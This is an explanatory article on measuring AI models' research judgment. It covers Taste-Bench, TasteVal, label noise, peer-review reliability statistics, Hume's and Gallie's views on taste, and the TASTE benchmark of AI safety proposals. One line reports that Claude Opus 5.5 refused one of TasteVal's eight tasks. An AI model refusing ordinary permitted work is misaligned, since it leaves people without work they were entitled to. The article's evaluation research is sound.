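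| Later work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The drop is large, but GPT-5.5 had the right answers when it made these ratings, and a fact can look decisive in hindsight. The last row also has only 69 questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was about as consistent on those as on the rest, it must have preferred the losing direction on most of them.

One reason could be that each detour in the benchmark starts with a direction some agent found attractive enough to try, and similar models will probably find it attractive too. A model that predicted what the recorded agent did next would get every detour wrong and every parallel fork right, because the record shown for parallel forks comes from the successful attempt. This explanation fits the results on engineering questions, where the models averaged 58.1% on parallel forks and 35.9% on detours, but not those on research questions, where the two averages were almost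 equal.

Reasoning for longer made no clear difference to accuracy. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2, and both changes could be due to chance. Both models reasoned longest about the questions whose evidence came latest, which were also the questions they did worst on.

Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' scores on Taste-Bench and SWE-bench Verified to find out whether Taste-Bench only repeats what existing tests measure. The correlation was 0.63, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two benchmarks could be measuring almost the same ability or nearly unrelated ones.

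Training did raise the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, from 30.0% to 47.9% on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Pan and colleagues showed one copy of the model the right answers and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy, which couldn't see the answers, to reproduce that reasoning.

Pan and colleagues also had the trained model write advice for a separate agent on 41 new programming tasks. The agent solved 14.6% of these without advice, 33.7% with the trained model's advice, and 39.0% when the advice always named the winning direction. Better judgment may not explain all of the gain from the trained model's advice. Pan and colleagues had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the advice also told the agent where those attempts had gone wrong and described a route that had worked. They didn't test advice from the untrained model,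 which would have given the agent the same descriptions with worse choices.

### Was the better branch the better decision?

Each branch of a parallel fork is run only once, so its result is noisy. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time after taking direction A and 40% of the time after B. If it tries each once, the chance that only A succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When exactly one succeeds, the label is therefore wrong 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of the time. With success rates of 90% and 10%, it would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

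Repeated runs would fix this, but it takes many of them. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, the expected gap reaches two standard errors at about 48 runs per branch. Smaller gaps need many more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point improvement about 36. Results may vary more on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to grow. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one run earned 19 of the 28 available points and another run of the same model earned none.

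Noise does less harm in training than in a benchmark. Errors in training can average out over thousands of decisions, but a wrong label in a benchmark stays in the answer key and counts against every model that chooses well.

The filters reduce the noise by an unknown amount. The four judging models saw whether each option had passed and what it had scored before they judged which had produced the better outcome. Their agreement therefore shows that the label matches the record, but not that the decision caused the difference. The filters also remove close calls, so accuracy on Taste-Bench doesn't measure how often a model makes good decisions in ordinary work.

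Pan and colleagues also had two people review 100 questions. After seeing summaries of the results, the reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of 200 judgments, or 85%. In 28 judgments, a reviewer saw no meaningful difference or thought the choice didn't explain the outcome. Excluding those, the reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of 172 judgments, or 98.8%. The filters had rejected 30 of the 100 questions, so this isn't quite a test of the published set.

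The reviewers may also have agreed because they knew which branch had won, much as Baron and Hershey's students rated a decision more highly when it turned out well. The reviewers had also chosen a direction before seeing the results, but Pan and colleagues report agreement only for the later judgments. The earlier choices would have been more informative because they could have shown how well people do on the same questions.

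Neither kind of fork quite restarts the agent from one saved state. In a parallel fork, the two attempts had already run separately, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged their situations comparable. In a detour, nobody ran the winning direction from the original fork. The agent chose it after seeing the other direction fail, and may have succeeded because of what it learned from that failure. The labels also depend on how capable the original agents were, so a stronger model could be marked wrong for an ambitious choice that it would have carried out successfully.

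### Restarting the whole project

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives every participant the same research problem, data and computing budget, and compares how far each gets. A model's score reflects all its choices together, so the researchers don't have to decide which individual choice was right.

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate choosing experiments from writing code. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the programs, runs them and reports the numbers without suggesting what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, within 120 hours of real time.

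The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task that is not in the benchmark. The Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text. The Researcher might test whether repeating the scarce Zulu pages works better than using the space for cleaner German ones.

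Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder without AI help in choosing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They measure a model against it with a compute multiplier:

M = C(expert, s) / C(model, s)

Here C is the computing time needed to reach score s, and s is the worse of the two runs' final scores. If the model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 0.25. Each model makes six attempts per task, and its overall score is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 and 0.5 cancel out. Models far from the experts' level are compared through intermediate reference models.

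| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
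| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The final scores use a scale on which a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level in less than half the computing time but finished only 14% further along that scale. Recent progress has also been mostly in how quickly models reach a good result. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

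The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. The comparison favors the humans, because it sets the average of a model's attempts against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it was only the Researcher.

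TasteVal and Taste-Bench rank models differently on taste. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5.0 on Taste-Bench, by 59.7% to 55.5%, but its compute multiplier on TasteVal was less than half of Opus 5.0's. Reasoning helped on TasteVal, where Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at the highest. That may be because a Researcher gets new results to think about after each experiment, while a Taste-Bench question contains no new information however long the model thinks. The two benchmarks may be measuring different skills, although both call what they measure taste.

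### Tasks chosen for quick feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. In much real research, people have to work out for themselves how to judge their progress. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures don't show how the models would compare with people facing the same uncertainty.

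Interpreting a score still takes judgment. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

TasteVal also assigns every participant a problem, so it can't measure whether a model would pick a worthwhile one. The tasks didn't draw out new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-generated solutions by novelty, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of all the human solutions. TasteVal therefore measures how efficiently a researcher tunes, combines and adapts known methods over 40 hours, which is useful but only part of research taste.

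### Which decisions can be replayed?

To replay a decision, an evaluator must be able to restore the starting point, run each option enough times, and score the results. The options also must not affect anything outside the restored copy.

| Decision | Can both options start from the same state? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which fix to try for a software bug | Yes | The tests may miss faults |
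| Which small machine-learning experiment to run next | Yes | The cost of repeated runs |
| Which of two program designs will be easier to maintain | Yes | Nobody knows what changes will come later |
| How to set up a months-long training run on thousands of chips | Yes | Even one extra run may be too expensive |
| How to answer an angry customer | No | The customer remembers the first reply |
| Which grant proposals to fund | No | The projects take years and affect one another |
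| Whether to merge with a rival | No | The company and its market exist only once |

In the maintenance case, replay can shorten the delay as well as supply a counterfactual. An evaluator could make two copies of a program, one with each design, and have agents make the same 50 changes to both. Within days she would know which design had caused more trouble. The result would be useful only if her 50 changes resembled those real users later asked for.

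For decisions in the lower rows, she could replay the decision in a simulation instead. A company's board could simulate a merger with its rival a thousand times, but the results would depend on the programmers' assumptions about how customers and competitors behave. To check those assumptions, the board would need records of real mergers, which also don't show what would have happened if the companies had not merged.

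## Is expert disagreement noise or a difference in standards?

Even if the board could see what would happen with and without the merger, its members might not agree on which outcome was better, because one cares about profit and another about jobs. Experts who rate research disagree too. A larger panel can average out their mistakes, but it can't settle differences over what good research is.

### What goes into a rating

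Suppose a funder asks several scientists to rate its finished projects from 1 to 10. The rating that rater j gives project i is

xᵢⱼ = qᵢ + cᵢ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the project's true quality, cᵢ is a bias about it that all the raters share, sᵢⱼ is the effect of the rater's own standard, and eᵢⱼ is error. A project of true quality 5 might get an extra point from everybody because the report is beautifully written. One rater adds another point because she values practical uses, and takes off two because she misread a graph. Her rating is 5, which happens to be right.

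If the funder averages the ratings of n people, their errors tend to cancel, and the error variance falls to 1/n of that of a single rating. Differences in personal standards also average out, but the result still reflects the average standard of the pool the raters come from. If six in ten potential raters want cures and the rest want explanations, the average will approach a compromise weighted 60 to 40, and it will change if the funder recruits from a different pool. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all the raters share.

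The model also assumes that q exists. If raters mean different things by quality, there may be no single number for their ratings to approach.

### Two committees for every paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its own reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, at least three per paper, and 166 papers completed both reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results:

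| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. But both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Committee 1 accepted 26% of the papers and committee 2 accepted 27%. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted about 7% and both would have rejected about 54%, so pₑ is 0.61. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time.

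*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous panel isn't a substitute for an answer key.

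The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for a talk or a special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, when about one would be expected by chance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern among grant reviewers. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Experts seem better at recognising weak work than at choosing among strong work, which is what a test of research taste usually requires.

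### What ten raters can do

Reliability can be put as a number, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things people are rating. It is also the correlation to expect between two raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters:

Rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, ten raters reach

R₁₀ = (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2/2.8 = 0.71

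while three reach only 0.43 and thirty reach 0.88. A starting value of 0.2 is realistic. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and they had about three to five.

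For NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence report a higher figure. They divided the variance of about 6,000 scores from 2014 into a part shared by a paper's reviewers (1.28), each reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and opinions peculiar to one reviewer of one paper (1.27). After they correct for leniency, half of the remaining variance is shared, so r is about 0.5. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, average scores from three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29, similar to the Norwegian figures. Reviewers of the same paper discussed it, which may have made their scores more alike than independent reviewers' scores would be.

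Whatever the starting value, the formula measures how close the raters are to a consensus, and the consensus can be wrong. Suppose a single rating's variance has 100 parts, of which 20 are shared, so that r = 0.2. If all 20 come from true quality, the average of ten raters correlates with quality at 0.85, and adding raters brings the correlation closer to 1. Suppose instead that only ten of the shared parts come from quality and the other ten from an unrelated fashion for certain topics. The correlation with quality is then 0.60 for ten raters, and adding more can't raise it above 0.71. The ratings and their reliability would look the same in both cases. Any benchmark that scores models by agreement with experts, including TASTE, has this limit.

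Cortes and Lawrence add that if a committee is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

Citation counts seven years later offer one test of whether the NeurIPS reviewers' consensus tracked quality. Among the 414 accepted papers, average review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was 0.22. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the result fits the idea that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence (0.25), perhaps because clear writing increases both.

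### Forty-three reviewers and 25 grant applications

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

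Those 25 applications were all fairly strong, though, which can lower measured reliability. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 applications to a different biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimates dropped and were sometimes exactly zero.

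Part of the drop occurs because the best applications differ less in quality. If differences in quality contribute a variance of 4 to the scores and everything else contributes 6, reliability is 4/10, or 0.40. Among the best applications, quality differences might contribute only 0.5, so reliability falls to 0.5/6.5, or 0.08, even though the reviewers are just as careful. The low figure still matters to a funder who can afford only one application in ten, because she has to choose among the best ones. But the reviewers in these studies used a scale meant for every kind of application, and they might distinguish strong ones better if that were their only task.

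Reviewers' scores can also be close together without being reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships, and attributes it partly to the generally high standard of the proposals. Among the four funders in the Norwegian data, reviewers for the Foundation Dam disagreed the least, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But their scores were also the least reliable, at 0.18, because the applications got such similar scores that even small disagreements could change their order.

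### An AI system as an extra rater

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and their ratings can be used to compare disagreement on different aspects of quality. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) used 45 papers with about two human evaluators each, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as the humans in a single prompt. The humans and the model rated every paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. The figures below are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two raters order the papers.

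| Criterion | One expert with another | GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |

Klotzbücher and colleagues put the model's overall agreement with the experts at 0.44, about the same as another human's, after correcting for the fact that an average of two people's ratings contains less noise than one person's. Without this correction, the model seems to agree with the experts better than they agree with each other. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

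The model predicted an expert's verdict about as well as another expert could, but that doesn't make its verdicts right. It may have learned the profession's shared biases along with its knowledge, or its training data may have included discussions of the papers. It also rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts did, on average, and avoided very high and very low ratings.

In the human column, experts agreed moderately about evidence and methods, and much less about whether a paper advanced knowledge or mattered to the world, which suggests that their standards differ more on the last two. Their disagreement about open science is odd, because whether a paper's data and code are available ought to be easy to check. The experts probably had different ideas of how much openness to expect.

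### Telling mistakes from standards

An evaluator can separate passing error from stable disagreement by asking people to rate the same work again after enough time to forget their first rating. If ratings from two different people correlate at 0.2, and one person's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, then 20% of the variance is shared, 50% is personal but stable, and 30% is passing error. If the second correlation were only 0.3, most of the disagreement would be passing error, and averaging the ratings would be the obvious remedy. The stable part includes mistakes as well as differences in standards, since a reviewer who misunderstands a statistical method will probably misunderstand it again.

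Hesselberg and colleagues use a similar division, from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise occurs when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise occurs when a judge is harsher about particular kinds of case, and occasion noise occurs when the same judge decides differently on another day. In the Norwegian data, adjusting every score for the reviewer's overall harshness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Nearly all the disagreement came from how particular reviewers rated particular applications. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, the funders would need the same reviewers to rate the same applications again.

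Another test is whether discussion reduces disagreement. If raters disagree because each has missed something, pooling what they know should move separate panels towards the same answer. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, had four panels of experienced NIH reviewers score cancer-research applications from a common set of 25. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters.

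| Stage | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but scores differed more between panels. Three panels initially gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. After discussion, their scores were equivalent to 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

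The recordings suggest how this happened. In one meeting, all three reviewers of an application gave it a 4. The chair said a 4 was very generous given their concerns, and all three changed it to a 5. The panel had agreed on what a 5 meant without telling the other panels. Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is still a good reason to collect ratings before people talk. Hesselberg et al. add that people may agree after discussion because they defer to a senior colleague.

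Evaluators can also ask experts for their reasons. After the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. In their comments, chairs distinguished papers whose contribution experts valued differently from papers in which one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Missing a flaw is an error, and showing the flaw to the other reviewers should resolve the disagreement. A reviewer who has seen the flaw and thinks it unimportant is applying a different standard. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and the 7% figure may be too low because people don't readily admit that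 they were wrong.

In the 2018 NIH experiment, reviewers differed in how they turned the same number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. But each reviewer was very consistent, says Elizabeth Pier, who led the analysis, in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. That looks more like a difference in standards than carelessness. Reviewers may only be using the scale differently, so that one person's 3 is another's 4, and clearer instructions could then fix the problem. But given the Norwegian result, general harshness probably doesn't explain most disagreement, at least at those funders.

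Deeper differences should show up as stable camps, groups of raters who agree among themselves and disagree with another group in the same way across projects. Suppose one camp gives a malaria test 9 and a theory of galaxies 3, and an equally large camp gives them 3 and 9. Both projects average 6. A new laboratory instrument that gets 7 from everyone then wins, although it is nobody's first choice. It may be a sensible compromise, but the funder should know that it is one, and she can't tell from the average. To detect camps, she needs raters who have scored many of the same projects, but most review systems give each proposal to a different handful of people.

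### How many raters does an item need?

The right number of raters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes work at Google Research that used a simulator to compare ways of spending a fixed rating budget. The researchers started from real data in which people had judged, for example, whether online comments were toxic. They then simulated tests of two AI models, one better than the other, with 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item. They considered a design good if it reliably detected the difference between the models.

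AI developers usually pay for one to five raters per item, which was often too few. For checking whether a model matched the majority verdict, adding items was generally better than adding raters. But a majority vote doesn't distinguish a comment that six in ten people find toxic from one that nine in ten do. Measuring that difference often takes more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right balance of items and raters, but a poor balance could give unreliable results even on a larger budget.

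These numbers may not apply to research, where raters are scarcer and the work takes longer to read. Even with enough raters, the ratings would show how much they disagree but not why.

A January 2026 proposal is to report a model's scores separately according to how certain the expert answer is. If 95% of experts give the same answer to half the questions on a test, and 55% do on the other half, a typical expert would match the majority 75% of the time. A model could also reach 75% by scoring 95% on the settled questions and 55% on the disputed ones, or by scoring 75% on both. The overall score would not distinguish these two models, even though the second gets a quarter of the settled questions wrong, where it is probably just mistaken.

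### True judges and contested concepts

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such disputes have right answers. In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both think it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom, which shows that each man had noticed something real that the other had missed.

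Hume held that some people are better judges than others. A true judge has good sense and fine perception, has practised and made many comparisons, and is free of prejudice. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of such people, not the average of everyone's opinion. He allowed for some blameless differences, such as a young man preferring Ovid and an older one Tacitus.

On this view, disagreement should shrink as the judges improve. The evidence from grant review is mixed. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. Reviewers responsible for assessing an application in depth showed about 6% less disagreement. Neither result refutes Hume, since specialist knowledge is only one of the qualities he asked for, and funders may send specialists the hardest applications.

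A bigger difficulty is identifying good judges when nobody can check their verdicts. An evaluator could plant known flaws in proposals and keep the reviewers who detect them. That would identify perceptive reviewers, but someone who never misses a statistical error may still be a poor judge of which questions matter.

W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that disputes about their proper use are part of what they are. Each is a term of praise for a complicated achievement, and people can reasonably give different weight to its parts. He imagined a sport in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points and no official judges. Every team has its own style, and its supporters argue that this is how the game should be played. The supporters all admire the same tradition, so they are arguing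 about the same thing. Their argument may well improve the play, but no further fact would show which of them are right.

Good research seems to fit this description fairly well. It can be rigorous, original, useful or beautiful, and scientists who admire the same great discoveries still rank those virtues differently. If Gallie is right, the rating model has no single q for such judgments, and a rater whose scores differ from the average may not be mistaken. But an incorrect proof is incorrect whatever one thinks research is for, and better evidence may settle some disputes that seem endless.

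In practice, a follower of Hume would spend the budget on finding better judges and trust them where they agree. Someone who accepts Gallie's view would instead have each camp score the model's choices separately. The funder would then have to decide how much money to put toward cures and how much toward explanations, because more ratings couldn't settle that.

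## Can a benchmark be built from experts who disagree?

Baig and colleagues used something like Hume's approach to build TASTE. They collected researchers' verdicts on a large set of AI safety proposals, worked out which kinds of verdict other researchers tended to share, and kept only those. That left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred one. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the preferred proposal.

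### Ten raters and 135 proposals

The project began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and wrote questions that could have prompted them, and Baig and colleagues added more. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI graders, reduced these to three. The 45 questions produced 135 proposals in total, each under 300 words.

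Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (the level of a typical language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

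Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Agreement within a pair would prove little, because Pier and colleagues found that discussion can bring a panel's members into agreement without bringing them closer to other panels.

| Rater's stated confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
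| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when raters had discussed the work and were also strongly confident, and discussion alone slightly lowered it. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the nine-point gain from discussion among confident raters could be luck. Averaging two partners' first scores, without any discussion, gave 57%, which is weak evidence that the conversations did more than cancel out noise.

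An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from transcripts of the raters' discussions by their main cause. In about a third, somebody had misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work, all problems that talking can fix. In 23%, the raters had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they had different standards, giving different weights to importance, novelty and practicality.

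To build the final set, Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals that one rater had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion, and used that rater's preference as the label. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. Of the 92 pairs that remained, 74 compare proposals written for different questions.

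Often nobody else had scored both proposals in such a pair. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from raters who hadn't discussed it with the person behind the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the result matched the label 77% of the time. The figure depends somewhat on the method. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another rater had scored both proposals. Agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals.

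Most of the labels also come from just two raters. One supplied 38 of the 92 and the other supplied 27, so a model that happened to share their tastes would do well.

### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict which proposal a particular rater had scored higher, and gave them the instructions the raters had received. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%.

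That range is about what guessing would produce. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. Rankings within the list therefore mean very little. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rose from 56% to 62%.

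Fable 5 may still have some real skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, with a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time. With the four most frequent proposals excluded, it scored 62%, and its gap to the human score on the same pairs narrowed from 17 points to eight.

Newer models didn't do reliably better than older ones. The three versions of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, each scored 48%, eight points below Haiku 4.5.

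### What does 77% agreement imply?

A perfect judge of research wouldn't score 100% on TASTE, because some of the labels must be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two raters each identify it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

If A is 0.77, then

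p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.54) / 2 = 0.87

Each rater is right about 87% of the time. Since one of them supplied the label, a perfect judge would score about 87%.

A model that is right with probability m scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

S = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

With S = 0.60 and p = 0.87, m is 0.64. A model that scores 60% is therefore right about 64% of the time, and wrong labels lower its score by about four points.

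These results assume that the two raters are equally accurate, which probably isn't true, because labels come only from confident raters who saw a large gap, while the scores used to check them could come from any rater. If the labels were perfect, the checkers would be right 77% of the time and the model 60%. If the checkers were perfect, the labels would be right 77% of the time and the model 69%. If the other assumptions hold, the model's true accuracy is between 60% and 69%.

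Another assumption is that all the pairs are equally hard. If half were so easy that everybody got them right, agreement on the other half would be only 54%. Raters would be right about 64% of the time on that harder half, and 82% overall.

It matters most whether the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, every rater prefers the worse proposal because of a fashion in the field. To reach 77% agreement overall, the raters need to agree on only 71% of the other pairs. They would then be right 83% of the time on those pairs and 66% of the time overall. A perfect judge would score 66% on TASTE, below the raters' 77%. Someone looking only at the ratings couldn't tell this case from the one with independent mistakes.

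### Objections to the comparison

The raters could discuss the proposals, while the models worked alone. The raters' agreement was clearly above chance only when they had talked. The designers reply that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking than from a scripted conversation, so raising its reasoning setting is the fair way to help it. But they accept that their result shows only that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. They didn't test whether several models would do better after a debate.

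Neither the raters nor the models had long to think. The raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models couldn't search the web for earlier work. In a separate exercise, raters compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that the raters had needed more time and a discussion.

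Baig and colleagues had also slipped two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, into a real selection round for the fellowship in December 2025. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The researchers think this partly shows that models can write respectable proposals and partly reflects the limits of hurried review.

Another complaint is that the filters remove the hard cases. More than 70% of the raters' scores were 2s or 3s, so requiring a two-point gap rules out most comparisons. The designers looked for cases where researchers agree because the right answer is unclear where they disagree. That is reasonable for an answer key, but it means TASTE mostly measures how well a model separates strong proposals from weak ones, not how well it chooses among the strongest. It also makes the low scores more striking, because the models failed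 on the pairs people found clearest.

The filters didn't remove all the disputes. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with other raters went against the label. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of those pairs and on 64% of the 63 pairs where most comparisons supported the label.

### Weak models or weak labels?

Raters who had never discussed a proposal with the labeler could still predict the labeler's preference fairly well. The pairs must therefore contain something that people notice and most models miss or misjudge.

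Some of the models' errors are easy to identify. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. The models also gave too much weight to the question. Under the instructions, judges should assume that every proposal answers its question well enough and consider only the quality of the idea. But on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question, the models often chose whichever answered it more directly. Fable 5 matched 31% of these labels with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

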